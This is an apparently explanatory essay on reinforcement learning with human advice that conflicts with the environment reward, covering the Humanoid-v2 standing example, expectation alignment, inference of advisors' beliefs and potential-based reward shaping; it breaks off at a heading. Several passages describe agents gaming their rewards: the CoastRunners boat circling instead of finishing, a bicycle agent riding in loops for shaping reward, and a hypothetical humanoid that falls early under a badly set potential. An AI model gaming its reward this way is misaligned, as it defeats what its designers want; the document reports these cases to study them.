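# When human advice conflicts with the reward an agent is trained on

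## The robot advised to stand: advice, reward and mental models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent takes, its environment returns a number called the reward, and training changes the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. This can take many trials, especially when the reward is nearly always zero or the task is very large, so researchers let people help by giving advice. John McCarthy had already described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told, in 1959. But a person may recommend behaviour that makes sense given their understanding of the task, while the environment gives a higher reward for something else.

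A compact example comes from Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*. The three researchers, at Arizona State University, used Humanoid-v2, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in the physics engine MuJoCo. Under this task's reward the best behaviour is to walk. They compared two kinds of advisor. In the "good advice" case the advisor's preferences copied the reward exactly, state by state. In the "bad advice" case the advisor preferred the robot in a "standing position". The authors grant that this second piece of advice may be valid in the person's mental model, meaning the person's beliefs about how the environment works, what the robot can do and what the task demands. They call it bad because it does not align with the reward. (The agent came close to the best achievable reward anyway, with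 a learned reward that ranked bent postures above straight ones.)

A web page showed the advisor two still images of the robot at a time, and the advisor chose one. The paper then contrasts straight postures with bent ones. A still image does not show speed, so the advisor could not say whether the robot should be moving. Advice to "stay where you are" is therefore an interpretation of the experiment, and "keep your back straight" is closer to what the clicks could convey. The two readings conflict with the reward to quite different degrees.

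### States, actions, policies and return

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) gives the standard description of such a task, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and a discount factor.

For the humanoid, the state is 376 numbers describing joint angles, velocities, masses and forces. An action is a set of 17 torques, one for each motor in the abdomen, hips, knees, shoulders and elbows. The dynamics are the rules, which may be random, for how the state changes after an action. Here MuJoCo computes those changes. The environment reward is the number the environment returns at each step.

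The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from the present step onwards is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Two further quantities recur in work on advice. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy from then on:

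Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

An optimal policy has the highest values that any policy can reach. The agent does not know the reward rule or the dynamics in advance, so it has to estimate these values from experience. The humanoid task makes this slightly harder because the observation leaves out the robot's horizontal position, which its reward for moving depends on. The agent therefore has to learn from the rewards alone that moving forward is worthwhile.

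Optimality in this sense is relative to R. Change the reward and a different policy is optimal, with the robot and the physics untouched.

### Forms of advice

Advice, in the broad sense, is any human input meant to help the agent. Najar and Chetouani define it slightly more narrowly, as signals a teacher can give "without executing the task", which excludes demonstrations. They distinguish general advice, which a person can write down before training ("never let the torso drop"), from contextual advice, which makes sense only at the moment the person gives it.

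A recommended action is the most direct kind of advice. The advisor names one action for the current state or narrows the choice to a few. This suits a robot in a maze better than a humanoid, because nobody can recommend 17 torques more than 60 times a second. An advisor would say "straighten up" instead, and a person or program would have to translate that into torques.

In an evaluation, the advisor scores what the agent has already done, for example on a scale from −1 to 1 or as "correct" or "wrong". This requires less of the advisor. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that evaluators need not know how to solve a problem as long as they can judge the result of an action. Corrective feedback also tells the agent what it should have done.

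To give preferences, an advisor usually compares two stretches of behaviour, though Verma and colleagues used single states. Each comparison shows which option the advisor prefers but not by how much, so an advisor who finds a straight back slightly nicer sends the same signal as one who thinks a bent back is ruinous. Researchers have tried many other forms of feedback, and the literature table in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes facial expressions and the brain's electrical response to errors.

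One common way to use advice in training is to turn it into a number, the shaping reward, and add it to the environment reward. Other methods adjust the agent's value estimates, adjust its policy, or override single decisions. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adjusts the policy, using a calculus for uncertain beliefs to let human opinion bias which actions the agent tries. The choice of method matters when the advice is wrong. If advice only influences which actions the agent tries, those actions are still evaluated by the environment reward, but a shaping reward, unless it has a special form, changes the total that training maximises.

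Around 1980, Hayes-Roth and colleagues divided advice-taking into five steps: receiving the advice, converting it into an internal representation, making it usable, integrating it with what the system knows, and judging its value. Najar and Chetouani observe that researchers often merge the last three into a single process. This makes little difference when the advice agrees with the reward. When they conflict, as when an advisor wants the robot to stand, the main difficulty is judging the advice, which requires a standard to judge it against.

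### What standing earns

The environment reward is one such standard, and for this task anyone can work it out by hand. Humanoid-v2 belongs to Gym, a public library of simulated tasks, and Gym's *Humanoid* page gives the formula:

reward per step = 5 + 1.25 × forward speed − control cost − contact cost

The 5 is a bonus for not having fallen. Speed is in metres per second. The control cost is 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, and the contact cost grows with the force of impacts, up to a cap of 10. Each step lasts 0.015 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time. The centre of the torso starts 1.4 metres above the ground, and the episode ends early if it drops below 1.0 metres or rises above 2.0. The Farama Foundation maintains the successor library, where the current version of the task keeps the same default weights. On the foundation's *Humanoid*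 page, the goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over.

Before costs, and without discounting, some simple behaviours come out as follows.

| Behaviour | Bonus for staying up | Pay for speed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at 1 m/s, fall after 200 steps | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Stand still for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Walk at 1 m/s, fall after 800 steps | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
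| Walk at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 1,250 | 6,250 |
| Run at 5 m/s for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 6,250 | 11,250 |

The advice to stand is partly right. Standing yields 80 per cent of a steady walker's return, and four times the return of a walker that falls after three seconds. A robot that walks at 1 m/s must stay up for 800 steps to match the return of one that never moves. Standing is a large improvement for an agent that cannot yet balance, but it forgoes the reward for movement, which makes up more than half of a fast runner's return.

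The costs do not change this order. With 17 torques between −0.4 and 0.4, the control cost cannot exceed 0.1 × 17 × 0.16, about 0.27 a step or 272 an episode, far below the 1,250 that a slow walk adds. The contact cost is harder to bound by arithmetic, and a fault in some software versions sets it to zero, but the returns of trained policies show that it does not change the order either. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports average returns above 11,500 on the previous version of the task, with all costs included. Under the documented reward for speed, a robot must move faster than 5 m/s to earn that much.

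Discounting, however, changes how good the advice looks. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, a steady walker still beats a stander by the same ratio, but a fall late in the episode hardly counts. A walker moving at 1 m/s now earns more than the stander if it stays upright for only about 160 steps, or 2.4 seconds. With the same per-step reward, advice to stand is therefore a sound precaution for a beginner when rewards are undiscounted, but soon becomes a hindrance when they are discounted.

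Agents have also learned to stand still without being advised to. Mania and colleagues found that the bonus for staying up led their search method to policies that stand still for a thousand steps. They took these to be local optima, policies that no small change improves although much better ones exist. They argued that the bonus discourages movements that cause early falls, which an agent has to risk to discover a gait. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for scoring. *ClipUp* (2020) describes the same problem and solution on Humanoid-v2, as does *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022). The bonus also makes scores misleading. Some earlier work counted a return of 2,500 as a success, which a motionless robot reaches halfway through the episode. Mania and colleagues used 6,000, which requires an average speed of at least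 0.8 m/s.

Rewarding a robot for standing can also help it learn to walk. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained another simulated walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 and scored every trained policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave clearly the best results. At 0, even a basic gait was too hard for the agent to discover, and at 5 it learned to balance but never stepped forward. Advice to stay upright is much like that bonus, in that some weight on it may help the agent reach the stage where walking is possible, while too much may keep it from moving on to walking. The walker, simulator and learning algorithm all differed from those of Verma and colleagues, so these results don't show how much weight the advice should have for the humanoid.

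The analysis so far takes the advice to mean standing still. If the advisor meant only a straight back, the result is different, because the reward formula has no term for posture. A robot that walks bent, with its torso at 1.2 metres, earns the same reward as an upright one moving at the same speed with the same penalties. Posture then affects the return only through balance, speed and effort, so a robot that walks upright follows the advice and still earns the reward.

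### What the person wants, believes, and what the reward pays

Calling the advisor's click on the upright image "advice" conflates three questions: what the person wants the robot to do, what they believe about the task, and what behavior the environment rewards.

Suppose the advisor wants the robot to walk fast, as the reward does in training, and believes that holding a rigid upright stance will achieve this. If that belief is false, the advisor is mistaken about the means and would withdraw the advice on seeing how the robot actually moves. This is a specification mismatch, in which the behaviour is good in the advisor's mental model but not the best under the environment reward. A mismatch can also start from a false belief about the goal. People in the experiment could compare two pictures without seeing the reward formula, and someone who saw a humanoid robot standing in one and crumpled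 in the other might reasonably think the task was to stand.

Now suppose the advisor knows that the robot is rewarded for speed, but still wants it upright because people will be working beside it. This advisor understands both the dynamics and the reward formula. The reward is a proxy reward, an incomplete measure of what people want. More evidence about which behaviour earns the higher return will not, and should not, change this advisor's mind.

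Both advisors click on the same image, as does a coach who wants the robot to walk and correctly thinks it should learn to balance first. An algorithm cannot tell from the clicks alone which advisor it has. Depending on the advisor, the right response is to correct the belief, revise the reward, or follow the advice for a while and then drop it. Verma and colleagues briefly acknowledge the ambiguity. They warn that people may wrongly credit their own advice for an agent's success, and they name both poor advice and a misspecified reward as possible sources of the error. However, their experiment takes the environment reward as given.

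Whether advice to keep a straight back is good depends on the robot's reward, and it is good advice under three rewards that other designers have written for simulated humanoids. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares several running tasks and gives its own a small standing bonus that the MuJoCo version lacks. The humanoid code for the simulator Isaac Gym, which *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints, adds a bonus whenever a measure of uprightness exceeds 0.93. In one task of *HumanoidBench* (2024), a collection of tests for simulated humanoids, the reward multiplies a score for forward speed by a score for being upright, so a robot cannot make up for a stoop by going faster.

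Even "stay where you are" is correct advice for some tasks. HumanoidBench has a Stand task alongside its Walk task, and *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (2024) evaluates controllers on both. If an advisor gives this advice for Walk and then for Stand, it changes from bad to good, even though the advisor's wants and beliefs stay the same. Verma and colleagues use "bad" to mean "not aligned with this reward", so the term describes only how advice relates to one reward function. We can't tell from the label whether the advisor has misunderstood the task or the reward has left out something that people care about.

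## Theory: how advice can be right in the advisor's model and wrong in the environment

An advisor who prefers the upright robot may be wrong about the task or may want something the reward leaves out. These two cases include four sources of conflict between advice and reward.

The advisor may hold false beliefs about the environment's dynamics. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that slips on hardwood and may get stuck in any room with a hardwood floor. An owner who does not know this gives it a low rating for cleaning the whole house except the living room. The same owner may give a high rating to a robot stuck in the living room if they think it cleans one room at a time by design. The owner wants clean floors, and the robot is rewarded for them, so the ratings are wrong only because the owner misjudges what the robot can do.

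An advisor can also understand the machine perfectly but have a goal that differs from its reward. In a standard test problem, a robot fetches coffee from a café. When it rains, the robot can either get wet or carry an umbrella, which makes it more likely to spill the coffee. Suppose the robot earns reward only for delivering coffee. An advisor who minds a wet robot more than spilled coffee will recommend the umbrella.

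A sound goal can be badly translated into numbers. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, note that people who write rewards often encode their own solution strategy as well as the goal, so a state may earn a high reward because it lies on the route they had in mind. They also mention bugs in the reward code. A program that converts advice into numbers can add further errors. In the humanoid experiment, Verma and colleagues scored the images by a knockout tournament, with the advisor's clicks deciding each match. An image that never wins a match gets the lowest base score. Even if the advisor judges every match correctly, the second-best image gets that score if it meets the best one in the first round, while a mediocre image with an easy draw scores higher.

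Finally, the environment reward may be faulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent did not finish the course because it could get a high score by crashing round in circles. An advisor who tells the agent to finish the race is right, even though following the advice would lower its score, because the score is a proxy reward that doesn't capture the purpose of the race.

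The umbrella and the boat race look the same to the agent because in both cases a well-informed advisor recommends behavior that earns a lower return. But after hearing the advice, the people who set the reward would keep it in the umbrella case and change it in the boat race.

### Expectation alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan, at Colorado State University, complain that work on faulty rewards rarely defines what makes a reward faulty. Their own definition treats a reward as a means to an end. A person wants some behaviour and writes a reward they believe will produce it. Whether it does depends on how well the person's mental model matches the robot's situation.

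The framework therefore uses two versions of the task, neither of which includes a reward. The robot domain consists of the states, actions, dynamics, discount factor and starting state as they are for the robot. The human domain is the person's mental model of these elements, written in the same mathematical form. The two domains share their states and starting state but may differ in their actions, dynamics and discount factor.

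The theory represents what a person wants as a set of expectations, each of which constrains how often the robot visits certain states. Occupancy frequency measures this by counting visits under a given policy, with less weight on later ones. An expectation consists of a group of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1. For the humanoid, "never fall" would set the occupancy frequency of the fallen states equal to 0, and "stay upright most of the time" might set that of the upright states above 0.9. The theory assumes only that a person's wishes amount to some ordering of how the robot should visit states, not that people have such numbers in mind.

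A person could in principle hand over this list instead of a reward. But it might be very long, and it would probably have gaps, because people do not think to forbid what they believe to be impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

Two definitions then link expectations to rewards.

- A reward is **human-sufficient** if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose under it meets all the expectations in the human domain.
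- A human-sufficient reward is **misspecified** if at least one policy that is optimal for the robot fails at least one expectation in the robot domain.

In this framework, the robot should find an expectation-aligned policy, meaning one that meets every expectation in the robot domain. The written reward is only evidence about those expectations. The framework covers false beliefs about the dynamics and false predictions of what the robot will choose. It does not specify whose expectations count when two people want different things, and it leaves out coding errors.

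### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem shows that sometimes no reward is both acceptable to the person and correct for the robot, so correcting a misspecified reward is not always enough. They prove it with a three-state example.

A robot stands before two switches, A and B. One takes it to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and it can't act after reaching either. The human advisor wants it to reach the safe state (occupancy above 0) and avoid the unsafe one (occupancy equal to 0). The advisor believes that A leads to the safe state, but it is B that does.

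The robot acts only once, so any reward comes down to two numbers: the reward for pressing A and the reward for pressing B.

1. If B earns more, the person expects the robot to press B and, as they see it, end up in the unsafe state. They reject this reward.
2. If A earns more, the person expects the robot to press A and reach safety. They accept this reward. The robot does press A, and reaches the unsafe state.
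3. If A and B earn the same, both choices are optimal. A person who considers both rejects the reward, because pressing B looks dangerous to them. A person who assumes that the robot will choose A accepts it, but the robot may indeed choose A, and one failing optimal policy is enough to make the reward misspecified.

Any reward that reliably sends the robot to safety therefore looks wrong to the person, so they accept only misspecified rewards. The paper concludes that methods such as inverse reward design have no single "true" reward to recover from the one the person wrote.

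The proof depends on the robot earning rewards only for its actions. If it could also earn a reward for being in an end state, giving one point for the safe state and none for the unsafe one would work under both the person's beliefs and the robot's. The person would expect the robot to press A, but the robot would press B and reach the safe state, as the person wanted. Similarly, an advisor who says "press A" passes on a false belief about the wiring. Saying "get to the safe state" instead lets the robot choose the switch using its correct model of the wiring.

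### Asking about the states that matter

The robot cannot see the person's expectations, but it can narrow them down from the reward the person wrote. Mechergui and Sreedharan show how when each expectation either forbids a state or requires a visit to it. They assume that the person expects the robot to act optimally. The person accepted the reward, so every policy that is optimal in the human domain must meet all their expectations. The person therefore cannot have forbidden a state that any of these policies visits, or required one that any of them skips.

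The algorithm runs as follows.

1. It takes the person's reward and computes the best achievable return in the human domain.
2. For each state, it checks whether some policy with that return visits the state. If none does, the state is possibly forbidden.
3. It also checks whether some policy with that return avoids the state. If none does, the state is possibly required.
4. It switches to the robot domain and looks for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one. Each failure adds a penalty.
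5. If the total penalty is zero, the robot follows that policy without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about the states that caused the penalty: "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s'?"
6. A yes makes the condition binding, a no removes it, and the search starts again. The process ends when a policy is found, when the binding conditions contradict each other, or when there is nothing left to ask.

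Each search is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints, and standard software solves these quickly. This works because a policy's return is itself a weighted sum, with each reward multiplied by how often the robot earns it. (As printed, the constraint for a required state asks for at least zero visits, which every policy satisfies. A working version needs some small positive minimum.)

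The authors tested the method on five kinds of grid world, with five random layouts for each grid size. In Walkway, for instance, a movable walkway gives the robot an easy way to some states, and the person does not know about it. The results for the largest grid of each kind were:

| Task | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
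| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The baseline in the last column is a simplified form of inverse reward design. It gives a high reward to the possibly required states and a negative reward to the possibly forbidden states, then optimises the sum. It takes less than a second but cannot ask questions, which may explain much of its disadvantage. Its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.9 around the mean of 3.6 on the Walkway grid. An older method that does ask questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

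Fourteen questions is few for a grid of 121 cells, where in the worst case the robot asks about every state. But the guarantee that the robot never violates an expectation rests on two strong assumptions. The algorithm was given the human domain, and a program that knew the correct answers answered in place of the person. If the robot's model of the human domain is wrong, it can mistake a forbidden state for one the person expected it to visit, and it will then cross that state without asking.

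People may also fail to work out the best policy for their own reward. The method extends to this case by assuming that people favour better policies but sometimes pick worse ones. A state is then possibly forbidden if at least one sufficiently good policy avoids it, and possibly required if at least one visits it. This makes both lists longer, so the robot has more to ask about.

### Goals too obvious to mention

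A tourist who does not know that the city has a metro asks a robot guide for a route to an art museum. They expect to walk past certain landmarks but do not mention them because, as far as they know, every route goes past them. If the guide takes the metro, it fulfils the request but disappoints the tourist.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, use this example to study expectations that a person never states. They define a bottleneck as a state that every successful path to the goal passes through, and assume that any unstated subgoal is a bottleneck in the person's model. The robot starts from a set of models the person might hold, finds the bottlenecks in each and treats them all as candidate subgoals.

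The tourist example also shows that the theorem about the two switches does not depend on rewarding actions. Suppose the robot guide gets a reward of *l* for each step at a landmark and *g* for each step at the museum, where it stays once it arrives. The metro reaches the museum in one step. The road takes one step to the landmark, where the robot can stay, and one more to the museum. The tourist, who knows only the road, accepts any reward with *g* greater than *l*, since the robot then has a reason to move on from the landmark. But the robot also knows the metro. Taking the road to the museum instead gives it one step at the landmark in place of one at the museum, which is better only if *l* is greater than *g*. In that case, the robot does best by never leaving the landmark. If the two rewards are equal, all three plans tie. No values of *l* and *g* therefore make the tourist's preferred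 tour the robot's only best plan.

Tulli and colleagues avoid this difficulty by adding to the state a record of which subgoals the robot has visited. Reaching the museum earns a positive reward only if the robot has visited them all. However, each extra subgoal doubles the number of states.

If the robot cannot satisfy all the candidates at once, it asks which ones the person wants. It plans its questions to minimise the expected number it must ask, assuming each candidate has a 50% chance of being a subgoal. It starts with the candidates it cannot reach. If the person wants one of these, the robot can stop asking because no policy can succeed. If not, it can rule out that candidate, which it would have had to ask about anyway.

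On 4 × 4 grids, this plan needed between 2.0 and 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every candidate. On 8 × 8 grids, it needed 3.2 compared with 11.6 in three of the four test environments. In the fourth, Four Rooms, both approaches needed 3.2. Each configuration was run three times, and a program again gave truthful answers. Studies with people were planned but had not yet been run. This method requires less knowledge of the person's mental model than Mechergui and Sreedharan's, but it covers only things that the person thought unavoidable.

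### Odd beliefs or odd preferences

Both methods need some knowledge of what the person believes, and advice alone does not reveal it, as with the clicks on the upright robot.

Take a courier robot with a parcel to deliver. Delivery is worth 10 points, and each minute on the way costs 1. A footbridge takes 3 minutes and the road takes 6. The bridge is perfectly safe, so it is worth 7 points and the road 4. The advisor nevertheless always recommends the road. Here are two explanations, assuming that a collapse would cost 10 points in all:

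| Explanation | Value of the bridge to the advisor | Value of the road |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that the bridge collapses half the time | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−10) = −1.5 | 4 |
| Knows that it is safe, but dislikes robots on it by 8.5 points | 7 − 8.5 = −1.5 | 4 |

The two advisors agree on the value of each route, so they give the same advice. If they sometimes make mistakes, they still recommend the road equally often. Under a common model of imperfect choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, each recommends the road 99.6 per cent of the time.

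The usual way to weigh such explanations is Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | advice) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(advice | goal, belief)

The last factor is the same in both cases, so even a thousand recommendations would not change the odds. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a more detailed rule of this kind for observers who watch someone act, then simplifies it by assuming that the person knows the environment perfectly. For the courier, that assumption would lead to the conclusion that the dislike is real, whether or not it is. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report that standard reward learning can make this mistake with real feedback.

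The difference matters as soon as the robot acts, because crossing the bridge gains the advisor 3 points if they are merely misinformed but loses them 5.5 if they dislike robots on the bridge.

Watching the advisor in a different situation can help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the parcel is urgent and the agent loses 2.5 points per minute. The advisor who fears a collapse now values the bridge at −3.75 and the road at −5, and recommends the bridge. The advisor who dislikes robots on the bridge values it at −6, and still recommends the road. This test works only if the dislike stays at 8.5 points. If it falls to 6.25 when the parcel is urgent, the two advisors' values match again.

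Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem becomes much worse if nothing is known about how the person reasons. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

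It would be natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but the simplest ones turn out to be absurd. Three of them fit the courier's advisor perfectly:

- They want nothing, and recommend the road out of habit.
- They want only to give exactly the advice they give, and always pick the option that pays most at once.
- They want to avoid giving that advice, and always pick the option that pays least.

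Each of these accounts takes little more to write down than the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to describe their biases. For any sensible account, there is also one of about the same length in which the person has the opposite preferences and is systematically bad at satisfying them, so we can't choose between the two by preferring the simpler one.

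Part of this argument is informal. The length of a description depends on the language used, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" one, and the claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture. But people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need some too, because it cannot learn them from behaviour alone.

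### Inferring what the advisor believes

The most direct assumption is that the goal is known. If the courier's advisor clearly wants only a fast and safe delivery, a dislike of robots on the bridge is no longer available as an explanation, and the detour must come from a belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this idea to recover the dynamics that a person believes in. They watch the person perform tasks with known rewards, and assume that the person chooses well by their own mental model:

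P(action *a* in state *s*) = exp Q(*s*, *a*) / sum of exp Q over all actions

Here Q is the value of an action under the known reward and the believed dynamics, in a form that allows for random choices. The method searches for the dynamics that make the observed actions most likely.

Knowing the reward is not enough to identify what the person believes. With only one task, their behaviour can always be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the best possible state. One remedy is to observe several tasks with different rewards, since a single set of beliefs must then explain them all. Another is to assume that the person is confused only about which action does what, so that every outcome they expect is one that some action could really produce. The method also requires access to the real dynamics, and the person's beliefs must not change during observation.

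Twelve people tested the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and played as though they underestimated gravity. The method found that a slower version of the game explained their actions better than the real one. To assist the players, a program then worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, and chose an action that would take it there in the real one. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

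These results support the method only indirectly, since nobody knows what the players believed. The assistance also reduced average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped players regardless of their beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that people can behave this way even with correct beliefs, if planning with the real dynamics is too hard and they use a simpler version instead. In that case, telling a player about gravity would not improve their landings.

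In most cases of advice, the goal itself is in doubt. Reddy and colleagues say their method can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that not knowing the rewards usually makes the correct dynamics too hard to learn. In a grid world with simulated users, they tried an existing approach that estimates rewards and beliefs together. It did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards.

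Gong and Zhang nevertheless estimate both together, using ratings of the robot's behaviour. They suppose that the person imagines how the robot ought to act, given what they want and what they think it can do, and rates each demonstration by how closely it matches:

expected rating = highest rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each *p* is the probability of one of the robot's *n* actions under the policy the person has in mind. The method looks for a reward and a set of beliefs that together account for the ratings. The vacuum cleaner's owner would give a low rating for the skipped living room whether they misunderstand the robot or care most about that room, but other demonstrations might show which explanation is right.

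The method also relies on several other assumptions. The researchers choose in advance which features of a state can matter to the person. They also specify starting probabilities for the person's wants and beliefs, and how much the ratings vary by chance. When two explanations fit equally well, as they do for the courier, the starting probabilities determine which one the method favors.

In simulation, the method learned from raters who wrongly thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. The robot moved on a 7 × 7 grid with one good corner and one bad corner. The error in the learned reward was 12.2, compared with 16.4 for the existing joint approach and 26.7 for a version of the method that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct. That version learned roughly the opposite of what the raters wanted. The test favoured the method because the simulated ratings came from a reward,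 a false belief and random noise, much as the method assumes.

Gong and Zhang also tested the method on the coffee robot, with 12 usable participants for a humanoid version and 12 for a plainer mobile robot. Before rating anything, participants said how likely they thought a spill was and how much they minded the robot getting wet. On average, the humanoid group thought a spill was more likely and minded the robot getting wet more, and the method's estimates showed the same differences. When the method instead assumed that participants' beliefs were correct, its estimates wrongly implied that the humanoid group minded less about the robot getting wet.

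The two researchers argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule out this approach, because the result applies when the person's way of reasoning is itself unknown. Once the way of reasoning is fixed, a reward and a set of beliefs together determine the ratings, so not every combination will fit the ratings a person gives. The researchers concede that more than one still may. The rule that links people's wants and beliefs to their ratings then serves as a normative assumption. If people do not rate robots that way, the method can attribute the difference to their beliefs or goals.

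They mention that once the robot has inferred the advisor's belief, it can tell the advisor about the mistake or behave as the advisor expects wherever that is feasible. The courier would either explain that the bridge is safe or keep to the road.

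## Theory: what can be guaranteed when advice is turned into reward

Suppose the environment reward captures exactly what people want and the advisor who recommends standing is mistaken. Training should then produce the same policy as it would have without the advice. Whether it does depends on how training uses the advice.

The obvious method is to pay the robot for doing what the advisor recommends. A programmer adds a bonus b to the environment reward for every step on which the robot stands still. Ignoring costs, the rewards per step are then:

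- standing still: 5 + b
- moving at v metres per second: 5 + 1.25 × v

If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, standing becomes the optimal policy once b exceeds 1.25. Discounting doesn't change this threshold, because neither behaviour ends the episode early. For a robot that can run at 5 m/s, the threshold is 6.25, because that is how much reward it loses per step by standing.

A smaller bonus leaves walking optimal but makes it riskier to learn. With b = 1 and no discounting, a robot that walks at 1 m/s must stay upright for 960 steps, instead of 800, to match the return of one that never moves.

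If the programmer rewards a straight back instead, the robot also gets the bonus when it walks upright, so walking still earns more than standing. But the bonus can make the robot slower. If it can walk at 2 m/s bent over but only 1 m/s upright, a bonus above 1.25 makes the slower gait optimal.

Bonuses of this kind have misled agents in practice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a reward for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly.

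### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and proposed a safe one. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high where the advisor would like the robot to be. The shaping reward for moving from s to s' is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

For an episode that starts in state s₀, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

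[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the robot starts. If the first term is zero, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so a policy that was 125 points better than another is still 125 points better. The same calculation applies from any later state, where the values of all actions drop by Φ(s) and the best action stays the best. The robot also can't gain extra reward by going around a loop, because it loses on one part of the loop what it gains on another.

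In a task that never ends, the first term vanishes as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. When episodes end, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this condition came after the original theorem, and that programs that learn a potential don't automatically satisfy it.

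The humanoid shows what can go wrong. Take γ = 0.99, so that standing through a long episode is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 500. Suppose that the designer leaves the fallen robot with a potential of P. Apart from Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, a robot that stands and then falls after T steps collects

500 × (1 − γᵀ) + γᵀP

If P is above 500, the robot does better by falling than by standing, and the sooner it falls, the better it does. A potential of 600 for each metre of torso height would have this effect, because the torso is still almost a metre high when the episode ends.

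Now turn the standing bonus into a potential. Let Φ be 100 when the robot stands still and 0 otherwise, including after a fall.

| What the robot does | Shaping reward at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Comes to a stand | 0.99 × 100 − 0 = 99 |
| Stays standing | 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 |
| Leaves the stand | 0 − 100 = −100 |
| Keeps walking | 0 |

A robot that begins upright and never moves loses 1 point per step, for a discounted total of −100. One that walks off at once loses 100 on the first step and nothing afterwards. Both totals are −100, so the advice cancels out of the comparison, however large the designer makes the potential. The advice still gives the robot an immediate signal when it recovers its balance after a stumble. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of legged locomotion, similarly explains that a potential rewards improvement, whereas a plain bonus rewards the current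 state.

In the simplest algorithms, which keep a table of action values, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. Bahrpeyma explains that a learner given the potential and one given the starting values choose the same actions, as long as their choices depend only on differences between values. The advice is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overwrites it.

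Ng and colleagues proved that no other form of bonus is safe without further assumptions about the task. Other forms can be harmless in particular tasks, but a designer who adds advice before training rarely knows the dynamics well enough to make those assumptions.

### Advice about actions

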